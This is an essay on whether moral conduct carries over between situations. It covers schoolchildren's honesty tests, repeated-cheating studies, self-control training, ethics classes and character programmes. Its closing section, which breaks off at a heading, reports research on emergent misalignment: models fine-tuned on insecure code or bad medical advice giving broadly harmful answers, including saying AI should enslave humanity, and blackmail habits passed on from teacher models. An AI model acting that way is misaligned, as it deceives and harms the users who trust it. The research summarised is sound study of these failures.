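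Some philosophers treat practical wisdom as a kind of expertise. De Caro and colleagues, for example, call it ethical expertise and argue that this answers most of the objections to traditional accounts. That may be right, but the evidence about expertise then applies to practical wisdom too. They would need to explain why this expertise covers the whole of life when other kinds cover only chess or radiology.

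If practical wisdom is a general power that any exercise strengthens, the record of attempts to train general abilities is discouraging. Working-memory training did not improve reasoning, and there is no obvious reason to expect hard decisions about morphine to strengthen judgment in general. Training has worked better for widely applicable rules, such as the law of large numbers, when people learn them through examples and practise recognising where they apply. Practical wisdom could partly consist of such rules and a great deal of experience in applying them. It would then transfer further than most skills, but unevenly, and it would be weakest where a person had the least experience.

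Darnell and colleagues' own account is similar. They say that practical wisdom develops through dealing with particular situations and may differ between people according to their profession and experience. They also call their explanation of how it develops the weakest part of their model, since Aristotle said little about it and modern psychology has not yet filled the gap. On such an account, the nurse's fifteen years of recording morphine would have done little to prepare her for the conversation about the café. Telling patients' families bad news might have prepared her better.

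## How consistent people's moral conduct is across situations

If honesty consists of narrow skills, a nurse's honesty in recording morphine should be a poor predictor of her honesty on her tax return. Psychologists can test that prediction without deciding whether virtue is a skill. They put the same people in several situations where they could gain by cheating and check whether those who cheat in one also cheat in the others. They are measuring cross-situational consistency, the degree to which people who act well in one kind of situation also act well in others.

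### Ten thousand schoolchildren

The best-known attempt, the Character Education Inquiry, ran from 1924 to 1930 at Teachers College in New York, in the research institute that Thorndike directed. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and the psychologist Mark May led it. To study deceit, they tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each (Fairchild, *Character Education in the United States*, 2006). The pupils' schools and homes included private schools, crowded city schools, a village school and an orphanage.

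The tests gave pupils a chance to cheat, lie or steal while nobody seemed to be watching. In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions, such as which of five words means the same as "astute". The researchers collected the papers and secretly copied them, then returned the originals in a later lesson with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work. Any answer that differed from the copy was evidence of cheating.

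In another test, pupils tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. With one wooden puzzle, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096, so a pupil who managed it had almost certainly looked. To test stealing, the researchers gave pupils boxes of puzzles, each containing a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle the class wasn't using. They had numbered the boxes by seat, so they could tell who had kept the dime. This seems to conflict with their own rule that examiners should avoid deceiving the pupils.

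Later tests measured generosity and self-control. Each child received a pencil case with ten things in it and could anonymously give some of them to children who had none. In another test, a small safe with a penny inside stood on each desk during a long written exam. The examiner had told the children not to touch it yet, and checked after each paper whether the dial had moved.

Children who cheated in one way tended to cheat in the same way again. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test months later. But different kinds of dishonesty, such as copying from a key and taking a dime, correlated at only about 0.2 on average. If half of all pupils cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60 per cent of those who cheated on the first test also cheated on the second, compared with 40 per cent of those who had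 been honest on the first.

### The doctrine of specificity

May connected these results with research on transfer. At a conference in Chicago in February 1928, shortly before the first volume of results came out, he said that habits "transfer only to situations that have elements in common". This was Thorndike's theory of identical elements, applied to morals. Most of the other speakers believed that teachers could build general traits. William Kilpatrick, a colleague of May's at Teachers College, hoped to build honesty into children so firmly that they would act rightly when the time came.

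Hartshorne and May called their view the doctrine of specificity. It holds that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether the child is aware of the act's implications. They saw no need to suppose a "mysterious entity residing within the child". They thought children adapt to the group they are in, like a boy who uses one vocabulary at Sunday school, another at the dinner table and a third in the alley.

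Knowing right from wrong didn't seem to make pupils consistent either. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) describes tests of moral knowledge that included true-or-false statements, such as that anyone who eats stolen apples will get a stomach ache. According to Fairchild, Hartshorne and May found no specific relation between an individual pupil's moral knowledge and conduct.

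*Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* identifies the Inquiry as one of four studies on which philosophers later mainly based the situationist challenge to virtue. But the results don't fully support the doctrine, because the average correlation would have been about zero if honesty in one kind of situation had nothing to do with honesty in another. The doctrine also allows for some transfer, since a child who sees that altering a paper and keeping the dime both betray someone's trust has a reason not to do either.

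However, some of the 0.2 correlation may have little to do with honesty. Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent pupils cheated less. A pupil who finds the questions easy has less to gain from an answer key, which would make her look honest on one classroom test after another.

In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the Inquiry's correlations. He set aside the least reliable tests and looked for a general factor, a single underlying quantity that would help explain pupils' scores on all the others. This factor accounted for 35 to 43 per cent of the variation, depending on how he did the analysis. The figure would be about 17 per cent for six completely unrelated tests, and 100 per cent if every pupil were equally honest or dishonest on all of them. Burton concluded that children have some general tendency towards honesty when they face temptation, but he agreed with Hartshorne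 and May that they are not simply honest or dishonest.

Burton thought that children could learn this general tendency in two ways. They might extend honesty from one situation to others that look like it, as Thorndike would have expected. They might also extend it through language, because a parent who calls both copying answers and illegally moving a piece in a board game "cheating" teaches the child to see them as the same kind of act. The second way resembles Judd's view that people apply a lesson more widely when they understand it in general terms.

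### Adding up many small acts

In the 1980s J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues, and separately Seymour Epstein and Edward O'Brien, used the argument from aggregation to dispute the conclusion Hartshorne and May had drawn from their low correlations. A single test is a poor measure of character because other things also affect the result. One pupil may leave the dime because he didn't notice it, and another may alter her paper because she is in trouble at home over her marks. Such influences tend to cancel out over many tests, so a total score is a much better measure than any single test.

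The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If single tests correlate at *r* on average, two totals made up of *k* different tests each should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.2 and ten tests in each total, this is 2 divided by 2.8, or about 0.71. So if researchers gave the same pupils ten tests one year and ten others the next, the two totals would agree fairly well, even though any two of the tests would agree poorly. The last column of the table instead shows how well a total predicts what a person does in one new test.

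| Tests in the total | Correlation with another total of the same length | Correlation with a single new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The Inquiry's results for generosity fit this pattern. Rushton and colleagues pointed out that any two of the five tests correlated at only about 0.2, but that the total score correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates. The tests and the reputation both came from school, though, so we can't tell whether the generous pupils were also generous at home.

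The middle column supports the belief that some people are more honest than others on the whole, and that the difference lasts. The last column is less encouraging for the nurse's friend, who wants to know about one answer to one question. Even if she had seen the nurse in 50 different kinds of situation, what she saw would correlate at only 0.43 with what the nurse does next. More evidence would hardly help, since the correlation can never rise above the square root of 0.2, about 0.45. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* draws a similar distinction for personality in general. What people do at a given moment varies a great deal, but their typical behaviour over long stretches is stable.

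The friend knows about the nurse's fifteen years of morphine records, which give her thousands of examples of one kind of situation, not 50 kinds. Suppose that, across nurses, honesty in one morphine record correlates at 0.7 with honesty in another and at 0.2 with honesty on a tax form. Average honesty across an endless series of morphine records would still correlate at only 0.24 with honesty on the tax form (0.2 divided by the square root of 0.7). More records make the friend surer of how the nurse behaves on the ward, but hardly help her predict how the nurse behaves elsewhere.

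The argument from aggregation also attributes too much of the inconsistency to accident. If the tests had correlated poorly because pupils failed to notice the dime or were having a bad day, repeated tests of the same kind should have correlated poorly too. But pupils were very consistent in whether they copied from an answer key. Some must have regularly copied answers and left money alone, while others did the reverse. A total score hides that pattern. Someone who is honest in nine kinds of situation out of ten will have a high total even if she is dishonest in an important one, such as her marriage.

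This is enough to support the modest kind of virtue that Badhwar compares to a mostly red skein of wool, but not a virtue that holds in every situation. Combining different virtues into one overall measure is harder still, because someone has to decide how heavily to weigh a lie against an act of kindness. *Measuring Overall Moral Goodness* questions whether overall moral goodness is a trait that applies consistently across people, cultures and contexts.

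### Do the same people cheat again?

More recent researchers mostly use tasks in which nobody can catch the person who lies. VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again* describes one in which people privately write down a number from one to eight, see a random number on a screen, and say whether the two match, gaining if they say yes.

The totals from two games can show whether the same people lie in both. Suppose 30 per cent of players report a match in the first game. Only one in eight should get one by luck, so about 20 per cent of the players must be lying. They play again, and 30 per cent again report a match. If lying in the first game had no bearing on the second, 9 per cent would report a match both times, compared with about 21 per cent if the same people lied in both.

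In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2024), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model to study 1,916 people. They measured cheating three times, up to three years apart, with different tasks in which a lie either earned money or got people out of tedious work. They found strong consistency in most comparisons. Personality traits such as honesty-humility, which includes being fair and hard to corrupt, were also related to how much and how consistently people cheated.

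This is the best evidence so far that some people are more dishonest than others, whatever the reward. The result may be stronger partly because the model allows for luck, which a simple correlation between two reports would not, and partly because the situations had the same structure, as the researchers say in their title. In each one, people could gain by lying about something nobody could check. That is closer to comparing how a pupil marks two different papers than to comparing the marking with the dime test. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann herself urges care in generalising from one situation to another.

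Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, chose tasks that were less alike. They paid 63 students, mostly of sport science, for spotting differences between pictures, throwing balls into a bucket, and hanging from a bar with their heads above it. The students reported their own scores without knowing that half of the picture pairs were identical or that a hidden camera was filming the other two tasks. Eight students (13 per cent) never overstated their scores. Another 44 per cent overstated them in one task, 27 per cent in two and 16 per cent in all three.

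Leisge and colleagues conclude that dishonesty was relatively stable across the tasks, but these figures are close to what chance would produce. About half the students cheated in any one task. If cheating in one task were unrelated to cheating in another, 9 to 14 per cent would never have cheated, and 12 to 16 per cent would have cheated every time. (These are ranges because the paper's counts by task add up to 103 cases of cheating, while its counts by student add up to 92.) The researchers based their conclusion on finding that the variation in the size of each student's exaggerations was not significantly above a threshold they had set. With only 63 students, this non-significant result is weak evidence of stability.

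*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* found a modest link between how 65 people behaved in two quite different tasks. In the first, they decided where to put each of 30 balls, and following the experimenter's rule cost them money. About a week later, they rolled a die and reported the result. People who had followed the rule more often in the first task tended to report lower rolls, with a correlation of −0.29. This link is only a little stronger than the average one between different kinds of test in the Inquiry.

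Schoolchildren again look less consistent than adults. Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who Cheats?*, tested the same Hungarian primary school pupils in two different school years and found surprisingly few who cheated both times. None of the eight characteristics they examined, including social status, school marks, patience and altruism, reliably predicted who would cheat. They conclude that adolescents' dishonesty is largely spontaneous and probably depends on the situation. They may be right, but they compared only two occasions, and we should expect a weaker connection between single occasions than between averages over many, even among people with stable characters.

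### Honesty and kindness in everyday life

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites two studies in which lying about a die roll for small change partly predicted conduct that matters more. In one, people who lied were more likely to travel on public transport without paying. In the other, by Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang, nurses employed by the Indian government who lied were more likely to be absent from work without a good reason. Reporting a die roll and turning up for a shift have little in common, except that a person can gain by breaking a rule when nobody is checking. The link therefore counts against the view that honesty is wholly specific to the situation, although it is too weak for a hospital to use in deciding which nurses to trust.

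People can be very consistent within a single job. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) measures how far taxi drivers took their passengers out of their way. Drivers differed a lot from one another, but each driver's average detour hardly changed between the first and second halves of 2013. Some drivers may just have been bad at navigating. The averages also cover many trips of the same kind, and even the doctrine of specificity predicts consistency in that case.

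In a 2016 study of more ordinary conduct, Kathryn Bollich, John Doris and colleagues had 186 people carry a device that recorded short snatches of sound over one or two weekends. They then counted moments when people expressed sympathy, gratitude and the like. Differences between people were about as stable as their habits of using particular kinds of words, such as prepositions. This result doesn't refute Doris's earlier argument that people lack broad traits, because people probably spend one weekend much like another, often in the same company.

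### Athletes in sport and at university

In the 1980s, Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields found that athletes reasoned less maturely about moral dilemmas in sport than about dilemmas in everyday life. They called this bracketed morality because players seem to set aside, or bracket, their usual standards during a game.

In 2013 Maria Kavussanu and colleagues asked about 700 student athletes how they behaved in sport and at university. The athletes reported more antisocial behaviour towards opponents, and even towards teammates, than towards other students at their university. They also said they helped and encouraged their teammates more than they did other students. Yet in most cases behaviour in the two settings was positively correlated, so athletes who behaved worse than others in sport also tended to behave worse than others at university.

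These two findings are compatible because a correlation depends on how people compare with one another, not on how well they behave. Suppose that Ann, Beth and Carla commit ten, six and two nasty acts in a season of matches, and three, two and one at university. The correlation is perfect, although all three behave worse on the pitch. Studies that report only correlations, including much of the research on cheating, can miss such changes.

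The athletes reported their own conduct, which weakens the evidence. Someone who readily admits to bad behaviour will admit to it in both settings, which raises the correlation. Athletes may also find it easier to admit to insulting an opponent than a classmate, since many players treat insulting opponents as part of the game.

### Consistency without transfer

If the nurse were honest on the ward, on her tax form and with her friend, that alone would not show that anything had transferred from her work. As with the bookkeeper, the cause could be her upbringing or a cautious temperament.

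Hartshorne and May concluded that whatever consistency their pupils had came from experience before the fifth grade and increased little by the eighth. If schools had been teaching honesty that carried over from one situation to another, older pupils should have been more consistent. Hartshorne and May also found that deceit ran in families to about the same extent as eye colour. They suspected that weakness in the face of temptation was inherited, though siblings usually share a home as well as genes.

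Low consistency is more informative about transfer, because the pupils had surely received different amounts of moral training in class, at home and in games. If training in one setting regularly carried over to the others, the correlations between kinds of test should have been well above 0.2.

*Why is cheating wrong?* (2008) reports that people who cheat as students are also more likely to cheat in their professional lives, and that honour codes, under which students pledge not to cheat, reduce cheating at university. But when Donald McCabe and colleagues surveyed 283 graduates in 1996, those from a college with a code reported about as much unethical behaviour at work as those from a college without one. The students were not randomly assigned to colleges, and the graduates were reporting on themselves. Still, it seems that the students' own tendencies persisted at work, but the extra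 honesty they had shown under the code did not transfer.

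## Whether moral training carries over

Only an experiment can show whether moral training carries over, and few experiments train people in honesty. But psychologists have run dozens on self-control, which many philosophers count as a virtue and which other virtues often require. The nurse, for example, needs some self-control to declare her £900.

### Practising self-control

Most of these experiments test the strength model, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues developed. In this theory, self-control works like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. If the theory is right, people use the same strength to hold their temper and to turn down a cigarette, so any self-control exercise should help with both.

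Researchers choose exercises that have little to do with the results they hope for. For about two weeks, people might brush their teeth with their weaker hand, sit up straight or avoid common slang words, all of which require them to notice a habit and override it. Researchers then compare them with a control group on measures such as aggression in the laboratory or success in giving up smoking.

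A 2010 meta-analysis of nine studies of self-control training found an average effect of 1.07 standard deviations, which would make the training one of the most powerful treatments in psychology. But three of the nine studies had reported extraordinarily large effects, one of them more than eight standard deviations. *Does self-control training improve self-control?* (Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2017) pooled 33 studies with 2,616 participants and found a much smaller benefit.

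| Studies included | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Passive control groups | 0.43 |
| Active control groups | 0.23 |
| Researchers associated with the strength model | 0.51 |
| Other researchers | 0.22 |
| Published studies | 0.37 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.13 |

Even the lowest of these figures is higher than the near-zero average for working-memory training, and all the studies tested far transfer. But the corrected estimate of 0.13 has a plausible range of −0.01 to 0.27, which includes no effect. Researchers associated with the strength model may have got larger effects because they ran the exercises more skilfully, or because they were biased in favour of the theory. Friese and colleagues also doubt that overriding habits produces the benefit. People who spend two weeks watching their own behaviour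 may simply start to take self-control more seriously.

*Does Self-Control Improve With Practice?* (Miles, Sheeran and colleagues, 2016) describes a more careful trial with 174 students. For six weeks, one group used their weaker hand for everyday activities. A second did computer tasks that required them to hold back a response. A third solved maths and language problems, and a fourth only filled in a weekly questionnaire. The researchers called the study "brain training" and did not mention self-control. On average, students in the first three groups completed at least 28 of their 30 sessions.

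Miles and colleagues then measured self-control in many ways. They recorded how much chocolate the students ate in what the students thought was a consumer test, and whether the students avoided taking advice from Asian people. They also asked about 27 everyday habits, including skipping lectures and gossiping, and had the students keep a diary for a week. The trained students did no better on any measure. Yet those who had used their weaker hand believed more strongly than the other groups that their self-control had improved, so the researchers might have reported a success if they had relied on that belief.

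The trial had about 87 people on each side of the comparison, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains* (Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial of 235 children aged 6 to 13, whose self-control is still developing. The children played computer games for eight weeks. Half practised stopping themselves from responding when a signal appeared. The others played the same games with the same stories, but practised responding quickly.

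| Measure | Group | Before | After | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful stops | Practised stopping | 56% | 62% | 61% |
| | Practised speed | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Chose to wait for a larger reward | Practised stopping | 39% | 48% | 66% |
| | Practised speed | 39% | 44% | 64% |

The children who practised stopping got better at it and were still better a year later. Both groups became more willing to wait for a reward, probably because they were growing up, but the training made no clear difference. It also did not affect how many coins the children shared, how well they did at school or their mental health. Before the training, children with better control had been more willing to wait and had done better at school. As with working memory, strengthening one ability did not improve a related one.

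Ganesan and colleagues suggest that training might work better if it made children want to use their self-control more. Nobody has yet tested this in children. Teaching them how to resist temptation may also help. A preschooler can learn to think of a marshmallow as a fluffy cloud. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alex Piquero and colleagues found that programmes teaching such skills to children and teenagers improved self-control by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced delinquency by 0.27 standard deviations.

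These results count against the idea that moral strength is a muscle, but they bear less on the skill model of virtue. Annas thinks a learner has to understand the point of what she practises, and brushing one's teeth with the left hand has no moral point. A fairer test of her view would give people reasons as well as practice.

### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

University ethics courses offer plenty of reasons, but researchers have rarely checked how students behave afterwards. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two studies of honesty in the laboratory and two of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, though he thought them too limited to support a conclusion. A 2017 review of ethics teaching in the sciences left out behaviour because nearly all the studies had measured reasoning,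 attitudes or knowledge.

Eric Schwitzgebel later worked with fellow philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer on an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, testing whether teaching students about the ethics of eating meat changed what they bought. They chose meat because purchases are easy to count and because most philosophers who write about factory farming think people should eat less factory-farmed meat. Cokelet and Singer expected the teaching to change students' purchases, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

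In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film at home. The other group did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know anyone was studying their purchases.

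*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a second experiment. The researchers taught the meat lesson to 730 students and compared the 113 who had receipts with 226 students from outside the courses. Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a similar experiment in economics classes at Occidental College, with a lesson about the climate and health. The Riverside figures below are for purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most small snacks.

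| Experiment | Taught about meat: purchases with meat, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside, first | 52% → 45% | 52% → 52% |
| Riverside, second | 51% → 42% | 52% → 53% |
| Occidental College | about 58% → 54% | about 65–67% throughout |

Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have bought meat a little less often. In the first experiment, the change lasted at least several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues write that meat purchases at Occidental College had drifted back to about their old level by the end of the academic year. But *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) reports a longer-lasting effect.

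In the first Riverside experiment, all the assistants who taught the meat lesson were vegetarians, so students might have been copying them. In the second, most of the assistants ate meat, and their students cut back by about as much as the vegetarians' students did. The film may have mattered more. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 37 per cent among students who watched it in class, and from 50 to 47 per cent among those who only read and discussed the article. The smaller fall could be due to chance, although the drop across all of that group's purchases, from 30 to 25 per cent, was only just statistically significant.

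The results call for caution because the researchers could not fully randomise who attended which class, and one test showed no effect. In that test, part of the first experiment, students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third used it, and 10 per cent of those in each group chose something vegetarian. Still, three experiments with real purchases had results in the same direction, each after only about an hour of teaching.

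In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the canteen was a fairly different context from the seminar room, since the students were hungry, among friends, and under no instruction to apply what they had read. But the content was almost the same, because the article said not to buy a certain product and the researchers counted purchases of that product. The transfer would have been much farther if the students had also become more honest, or had applied the article's reasoning to something it did not mention. For example, a student who had absorbed the article's principle that a pleasant taste does not justify great suffering might also stop buying cheap clothes made in dangerous factories.

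The closest thing to such a check was a questionnaire. Students in the meat group were more likely than the others to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical (43 per cent compared with 29 per cent in the first experiment), but their opinions on casual sex and illegal music downloads were no different. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because an argument about animal suffering gives students no reason to change their minds about music downloads.

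Teaching did not always work even on its own topic. After reading Singer's argument that people should give to the poor instead of spending on luxuries, the charity group was slightly less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or realised how much they would have to give up to follow it. Nobody checked whether they gave more to charity.

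### The conduct of ethics professors

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust ran a series of studies to see whether a career in ethics has a larger effect than a single class, which may change what students eat. They compared ethicists with other professors and found no general difference in charitable giving, blood and organ donation, voting, or how often people called their mothers. When they sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, ethicists replied about as often as anyone else. Ethics books that mainly professors and advanced students would borrow were more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

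Ethicists did have stricter opinions on some subjects. In a survey published in 2014, 60 per cent of them said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But the two groups reported eating meat at about the same rate. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was meat. These ethicists condemned eating it more and reported eating less of it.

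An earlier study of philosophy conferences found another exception. Audiences at ethics sessions were generally as likely as those at other sessions to talk during a lecture, let the door slam and leave rubbish behind, but people at environmental ethics sessions left less rubbish. Littering is closely related to the subject they studied, though people who dislike litter may also be more likely to study environmental ethics.

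These studies don't show that studying ethics fails to improve people. Nobody measured the ethicists before they took up the subject, and they might have behaved worse without it. Several of the measures concern minor behaviour, and others rely on professors' own reports. Much academic ethics also deals with questions that never arise in ordinary life. Departments promote people for good articles, regardless of their private conduct. The studies still count against the hope that long practice in moral reasoning will by itself produce noticeably better conduct. That is awkward for Annas if an expert's ability to give reasons is supposed to help her act well, but less so for Stichter, who thinks people become good by practising good conduct.

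Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the ethicists' results with the students'. One is that people tend to behave like their peers, and a class discussion may change what students believe their peers think, while an ethicist's colleagues stay the same. The other is that philosophy may change people mostly when they first encounter it, in which case the professors would already have changed as undergraduates.

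### Character lessons in schools

Schools give children both reasons and practice. Character-education programmes teach virtues such as honesty and respect, and programmes in social and emotional learning teach skills such as calming down and settling arguments. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 214 studies of character education, Brown and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24. That year Christina Cipriano and colleagues reviewed 424 studies of social and emotional programmes, covering more than half a million pupils, and found improvements in skills, behaviour and schoolwork.

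In older meta-analyses, Joseph Durlak and colleagues (2011) looked mostly at results soon after a programme ended, and Rebecca Taylor and colleagues (2017) looked at results at least six months later.

| Outcome | Durlak and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional skills | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Positive social behaviour | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Fewer conduct problems | 0.22 | 0.14 |

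The largest gain is in skills such as recognising what someone in a story is feeling, and these skills often resemble the lessons. The effects on behaviour are smaller in both columns. The columns cover different sets of programmes, so we can't be sure how much any one programme's benefits faded.

These averages also combine different kinds of evidence. Pupils who have spent a year hearing about kindness know which answers are expected on a questionnaire about it. Teachers see what pupils do, but many of the teachers who rated pupils had also taught the lessons and wanted them to work. Trained observers and school records are more reliable, but they usually cover only the classroom and playground, so an improvement there does not show that a child is also kinder at home.

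In a large American trial, the Social and Character Development Research Consortium tested seven programmes in 84 randomly assigned primary schools and followed the pupils from third to fifth grade. Parents as well as children and teachers filled in questionnaires. On average, the programmes had no effect on any of 20 outcomes, including behaviour and the atmosphere in the school. The control schools often had character lessons too, so the trial compared new programmes with existing ones. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with large, general benefits.

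The best evidence of change outside school comes from Becoming a Man, a programme for teenage boys in poor parts of Chicago. In one exercise, a boy holds a ball and his partner has 30 seconds to get it. The boys nearly always fight over it, and the leader then asks why nobody asked for the ball. The programme aims to teach them to stop and think before reacting. In two trials, Sara Heller and colleagues (2017) offered places to boys at random, then looked at police records. While the programme was running, it reduced participants' arrests by 28 to 35 per cent, and their arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 per cent. In the first trial, the difference in arrests did not last after the programme ended.

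Police records do not depend on what the boys or their teachers hoped for, and the street is a very different setting from the classroom. But the boys had practised handling confrontations, and they got into fewer violent ones. As with the students and meat, the training carried over to a new setting, but the task was much the same. Nobody tested whether the boys also became more honest or generous.

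### General skills or virtues for each role

How far character training should spread depends partly on what it teaches. In *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, Narvaez and Lapsley (2005) propose teaching morality the way we train experts. They divide character into four processes: noticing moral issues, judging what to do, wanting to do it, and carrying it out. Each process consists of seven skills with three parts each, which gives the list of 84 mentioned earlier. A pupil would practise a skill, such as seeing things from another person's point of view, in a school that rewards it, while learning the theory behind it and getting feedback from someone more expert.

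Most of these skills do not belong to a particular role. A pupil who learns to take another person's point of view could in principle use that skill as a friend, a manager or a mother. If virtue consists of such skills, good teaching could prepare people for situations they have never met. But people also use working memory everywhere, and training it did little to improve their performance on tasks unlike the exercises.

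Perry Glanzer, a professor of education at Baylor University, argues in an essay for Christian Scholar's Review that people usually have to learn a virtue separately in each of their roles, so a patient parent still has to learn to be a patient driver. He compares this with his experience in sport, where hitting a baseball gave him hand-eye coordination that later helped with tennis and racquetball, but he had to learn a different swing for each. He therefore recommends specific practice with a mentor in each role. For example, a husband who wants to be more encouraging might write his wife five encouraging notes a week.

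Hartshorne and May found an average correlation of about 0.2 between pupils' honesty in different situations. Glanzer, who relies on their work, overstates this result when he writes that they found no correlation. He also cites a study of Baylor students, who mostly credited friends, chaplains and Bible-study leaders, and rarely professors, with helping them develop virtues. Their answers show whom they remember as important, but don't show whether a virtue they learned in one role appeared in another.

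His advice is still the safer choice for someone who wants to improve in a particular role, because there is much better evidence for direct practice than for far transfer. It also takes a lot of practice, since people have many roles and keep acquiring new ones. A teacher could combine the two approaches by having pupils practise one skill in several roles and compare the cases, as Gick and Holyoak's students compared stories.

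An experiment could test these predictions against each other. A firm could randomly divide its new bookkeepers into three groups. The first would learn strict routines for keeping honest accounts. The second would learn the same routines, discuss why they matter and compare them with cases from family life and taxes. The third would take an equally interesting course on spreadsheets. A year later, researchers would measure everyone's honesty at work and, without their knowledge, in an unrelated part of life, for example by checking whether they return the extra money when a stranger overpays them. If Glanzer is right, the first group should be more honest than the third at work but hardly more honest with the stranger. If people can learn honesty as a general skill, the second group should be more honest in both settings.

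Nobody has run this experiment, or anything close to it, for honesty, courage or generosity. It would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The researchers would also have to tempt people to be dishonest in their private lives without telling them, which an ethics committee might well forbid. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues did get permission to look at students' food receipts in secret, but those are less embarrassing than a record of keeping someone else's money.

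## Whether trained conduct carries over in language models

Researchers can run a kind of experiment on language models that nobody has run on bookkeepers. They can take two identical copies of a model, reward one for good conduct in a single field, and then test both in other fields, in situations that encourage misconduct. Because the copies start out the same, earlier differences in ability or training can't explain the result.

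A language model is a program that continues text, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A test is out-of-distribution if its cases differ in kind from those in the training data. Researchers use the term much as psychologists use "far transfer", and it is just as hard to measure how far a test is from the training data.

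A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users intend, for example by deceiving people or helping someone do harm. Researchers usually measure misalignment with evaluations, which are sets of test cases and a method for scoring the model's responses.

### Insecure code and bad medical advice

The best-known case of trained conduct spreading widely involves bad conduct. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant giving users insecure code. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. When asked for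 philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humanity. It sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice.

Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can lead to broad bad conduct, which they called emergent misalignment. They found it in several models, including one from Alibaba Cloud. According to Nature Asia, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, because the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned elsewhere when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have come from examples of an assistant harming people who trusted it.

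About four in five answers to the unrelated questions were still acceptable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get bad answers from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. So the spread depends on the original model as well as on the new examples. They also varied the pace of training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved in general, and found no strong case of one.

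Training a model to give bad medical advice can also worsen its conduct outside medicine. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers about health. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores fell by an average of 0.33 on two health evaluations and by a similar average, 0.36, on three evaluations of conduct outside health.

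A language model can pick up unwanted conduct even from training examples that look harmless. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. Developers commonly train a new model on examples written by an existing one, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda studied two habits that a new model had largely picked up this way: confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived fictional scenario. For each habit, they found small sets of questions where using a different teacher's answers removed the habit, but leaving the questions out did not. They do not yet know which features of the data pass the habits on.

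### Rewarding good conduct only in health conversations

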